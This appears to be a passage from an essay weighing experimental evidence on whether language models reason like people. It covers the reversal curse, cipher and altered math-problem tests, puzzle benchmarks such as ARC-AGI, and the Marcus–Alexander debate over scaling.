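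Mitchell's own work shows that such controls are useful but hard to interpret. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", then repeated them with the alphabet in a new order. People still did well, but the models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. The models' original failure may therefore have had more to do with counting than with analogy.

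Unequal test conditions can also create a difference between people and models. Researchers had found that language models did worse than people on sentences with several nested clauses. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had not. When given a short prompt with a few examples, large models did better than the people.

### The reversal curse

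Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Language models often can't, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented facts about fictitious people, wrote each in 30 different ways, and trained GPT-3 on them. After training on sentences like "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description. Given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time.

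In the opposite experiment, where names came first in training, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. This held for models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Increasing the training set from about 3,000 to 40,000 examples didn't help.

Yet the models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they could make the inference. Training had not stored the fact in a form that worked in both directions. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because training on "A is B" adjusts the weights only to make B more likely after A.

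In principle, the network has the information it needs. By the rules of probability,

$$p(\text{name}\mid\text{description})=\frac{p(\text{name})\,p(\text{description}\mid\text{name})}{p(\text{description})}$$

so a program could try each name in turn and pick the one that makes the description most likely. Ordinary training doesn't teach the network to do this. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of the result for a simplified model. Training on facts in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

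More text of the same kind would therefore help only if it stated the facts in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because most facts are rare. A film star's birthplace will appear in many phrasings, but a village mayor's may appear only once, and so in only one order.

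A different training objective helps with the reversal curse. Llama, which predicts the next token, scored 0% on one reversal task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), while GLM, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80%. Golovneva and colleagues got far better results on reversal by training models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text. The reversal curse therefore looks like a qualitative gap in next-token training but not in neural networks generally, and the remedies are also statistical.

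However, the remedies may not make networks store facts as people do. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined networks that had learned to reverse facts and found little sign that a single representation served both directions. The networks seemed to store each fact as two separate entries. People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3. Whether a person stores "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" as one entry or two is unknown.

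### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages written with every possible shift. It did well only on the three shifts common on the internet: 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (a convention on message boards). It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. Shifting by two letters is the same as shifting by one letter twice, so GPT-4 was evidently not applying a general rule.

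The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks that are about equally difficult.

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rarer task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |
| Sort numbers, smallest first | 82% | Sort numbers, largest first | 80% |

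Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many examples of this calculation. The last row is a control. The two ways of sorting numbers appear about equally often on the web, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both, so reverse order itself was not the problem.

GPT-4 also decoded likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones. With the common shift of 13, it got 51% of the likely sentences right and 13% of the unlikely ones. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

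Bayes' rule helps explain this. Suppose a model's rough decoding favours the correct sentence over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. This is a sensible way to read smudged handwriting, but decoding a cipher requires no guessing.

After OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in September 2024, McCoy's team repeated some of the tests on it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the difference between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. O1-preview joined second letters correctly 99.9% of the time. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with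 the same letter, it again did better in alphabetical order.

Better instructions also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that they brought the largest gains on rare shifts, possibly because they included what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. Its tests included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind the leading models of 2026. A few lines of code can decode any shift perfectly.

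People are also better at what they have practised, and most would sort words into reverse alphabetical order more slowly than into alphabetical order. But a person with a pencil who can decode a cipher that shifts letters by 1 can presumably decode one that shifts them by 2. GPT-4's failure was therefore good evidence that it worked differently from a careful person, but not that the limit was permanent, since most of the failure disappeared in the next generation of models.

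### Altered school problems

GSM8K is a widely used set of school math word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and most did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Scores fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

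They also emphasized how much scores varied between sets of new problems. Gemma 2 9B's best set was more than 12 percentage points above its worst. This is less telling than it sounds. Imagine a model with an 80% chance of getting any problem right. On sets of 100 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. A variation of 12 points shows that the model makes mistakes, which its average score had already shown.

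The lower average is more informative because it might mean that models had memorized the original problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

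A non-significant change can still be real, and 21 of the 25 models in the original study did better on the old problems. If each model had been equally likely to do better or worse on them, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 times. But all the models faced the same 100 old problems. If those were slightly easier, nearly all the models would do better on them without having memorized anything.

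Długosz and colleagues also found different weaknesses in different models. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, stopped doing worse on the new problems when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. Another small model, Gemma 2B, improved when the prompt made it list the quantities before solving the problem. All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion weights, so these results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

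Mirzadeh and colleagues got a stronger result, which the retest didn't cover, by adding remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. One small model's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview did significantly worse. Models often did no better after being shown eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the extra remark.

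This looks like a habit learned from school problems, where nearly every number matters. Children learn it too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 children, 76 used the numbers to work out an answer. An adult would probably notice the trick, but both models and people can learn to treat a problem as an exercise without considering what it describes, so this failure alone doesn't separate them.

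### Towers and river crossings

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n-1$ moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

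Ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, both failed completely. Near that level, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't prevent the failure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for such tasks.

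*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to its human author, objected that a complete list of moves for a large tower doesn't fit in the available space, and that the models may have stopped early because they recognized this. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the scoring still counted these cases as failures. The comment also argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

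Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in July 2025. When they used only solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. But on the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at about eight disks, even when they worked in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, which fit easily within 64,000 tokens, so lack of space can't explain every failure.

Small errors could make a model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi collapse as disks are added, even if the model is equally reliable on each move. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete a five-disk tower 73% of the time, an eight-disk tower 8% of the time and a ten-disk tower almost never. This would also explain why telling the models the procedure didn't help, since they may have known it already and made mistakes carrying it out.

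A person who had to write down the 255 moves that solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, without disks to look at, would probably make mistakes too. With the disks in front of her, she could see where each one was and would notice an illegal move, so a fair test would compare her with a model that can check the position after each move. A model could also write a short program to print the moves, but that would be weak evidence of understanding because the program is in many textbooks.

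### Puzzles and problems that models have since solved

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing answers doesn't help. The third version consists of small video games without instructions, and the player must discover both the rules and the aim. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

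| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

People averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, while models scored 3% in May 2025. Fourteen months later, a model scored well above the human average. The earlier gap had looked like good evidence that models could not learn new rules from a few examples. Part of the gain may come from practice at this kind of test, since developers can train models on thousands of similar puzzles. But further training removed the failure, so it was not a qualitative gap in neural networks.

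Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but the higher one suggests that much of the shortfall came from difficulty keeping track of a long game rather than an inability to discover rules. That difficulty also matters, because a person keeps track without special software.

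The FrontierMath scores come from slightly different problem sets because Epoch AI corrected many errors in June 2026. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra later solved the only problem in the corrected set that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Unsolved problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved one that had been open for 60 years using ChatGPT, which supplied the main idea. News reports naturally cover the successes, but when researchers gave AI a fixed budget to attempt 68 open Erdős problems, it solved two.

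Two out of 68 is a low rate, but it is hard to say what a good rate would be. Mathematicians had already failed to solve many of these problems, and a professional with a similar budget might not have solved any. The result shows that models are far from solving whatever people ask, but it doesn't reveal a difference between models and people. Even two solutions count against the claim that models can only repeat what is in their training data.

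### What the gains show

These gains count against the critics' claim that networks could never do such things, but they don't show that more text was enough. O1-preview and its successors were also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Both changes are compatible with learning from data in the broad sense. But reinforcement learning adds a kind of data that no collection of text contains, and writing out the reasoning changes what a model can compute, as the example of the shuffled cups showed.

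These contributions are difficult to separate. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models that could use the same number of tokens over several attempts. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, an older set of problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 one. People found the 2025 competition easier, so the difficulty of the problems is unlikely to explain the larger lead. The ordinary models may have done better on the older problems because they had seen them in training. If so, the older tests understated what the reasoning models' additional training had achieved.

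Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, told Nautilus that the systems behind recent mathematical results are no longer pure language models, because developers connect them to symbolic systems. This is weak evidence that human reasoning needs symbols, because a network that sends a calculation to a program still learned through training what to calculate and what to do with the result, and people use calculators too. Zenil also said that those who believed in pattern matching and more data had turned out to be more right than he expected.

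Zenil also reported that some newer models did worse than older ones on his test, which involves finding and continuing patterns in data. He suspects that developers are optimizing models for tests based on human abilities. If he is right, that is a good reason to distrust those tests as measures of general intelligence. The lower scores matter less for whether machines can replicate human cognition, because Zenil designed his test not to depend on what people can do.

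Some differences remain. Models are unreliable in ways that are hard to predict, so the same system may solve a research problem and then build a chess page full of impossible positions. They still need far more language than a child does. They are also weak at research when nobody has defined the problem for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in a similar attempt at one of the papers.

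Two papers are too few to reveal a trend, and people's research often fails as well. But a plausible cause of the models' weakness is that experts may need months to decide whether a research idea was worth pursuing, which leaves reinforcement learning with few judgments to learn from. If so, more text will do little to help.

### Forecasts of a wall

Gary Marcus has predicted for years that networks trained on more and more data would not reach real understanding. He called GPT-2 an experiment that had so far failed, and in March 2022 he published the article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Later that year the blogger Scott Alexander argued with him about what GPT-3's failures proved.

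Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but argued that it still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find many failures in its reasoning about time, causes and physical objects. Alexander declined because he expected the same. They seem to have been right, since GPT-4 scored 2% on a simple cipher, but a bet on a prediction they shared could not have settled their disagreement.

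They disagreed about what such mistakes meant. Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 had roughly 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 and made fewer mistakes. By a very rough estimate, the human brain has 1,000 times as many connections as GPT-3 has weights. He saw no reason to conclude from the mistakes of such small systems that larger ones would fail too. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% of them right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child proves little, but five-year-olds do make many mistakes in reasoning without lacking whatever adults have.

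Marcus was wrong if he meant that models would soon stop improving. Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index were still rising in September 2026, and the results on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath are even stronger evidence against a wall in 2022. He has a better case if he meant that adding text to the same design would not be enough, since developers have added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. That case depends on whether those additions count as the symbols he wanted. Alexander gave a 66% chance that the first artificial general intelligence would not depend on people deliberately adding symbolic systems, a forecast that is still unresolved.

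Supporters of scaling often accuse critics of replacing each test that machines pass with a harder one. Sometimes the replacement is reasonable. Alexander recalls Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that a program able to beat grandmasters at chess would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any such abilities, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. Chollet openly changes his tests because he wants to measure whatever is still easy for people and hard for AI.

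Critics are less reasonable when they announce after every success that the machine still lacks real understanding, but never describe a result that would count as having it. Supporters of scaling can also change their claim after the fact. Someone who claimed in 2020 that larger models and more text would be enough can't simply count the gains from reinforcement learning as confirmation. Either side could avoid this problem by naming a task in advance, specifying the kind of training and the tools allowed, and saying what score by what date would change its mind.
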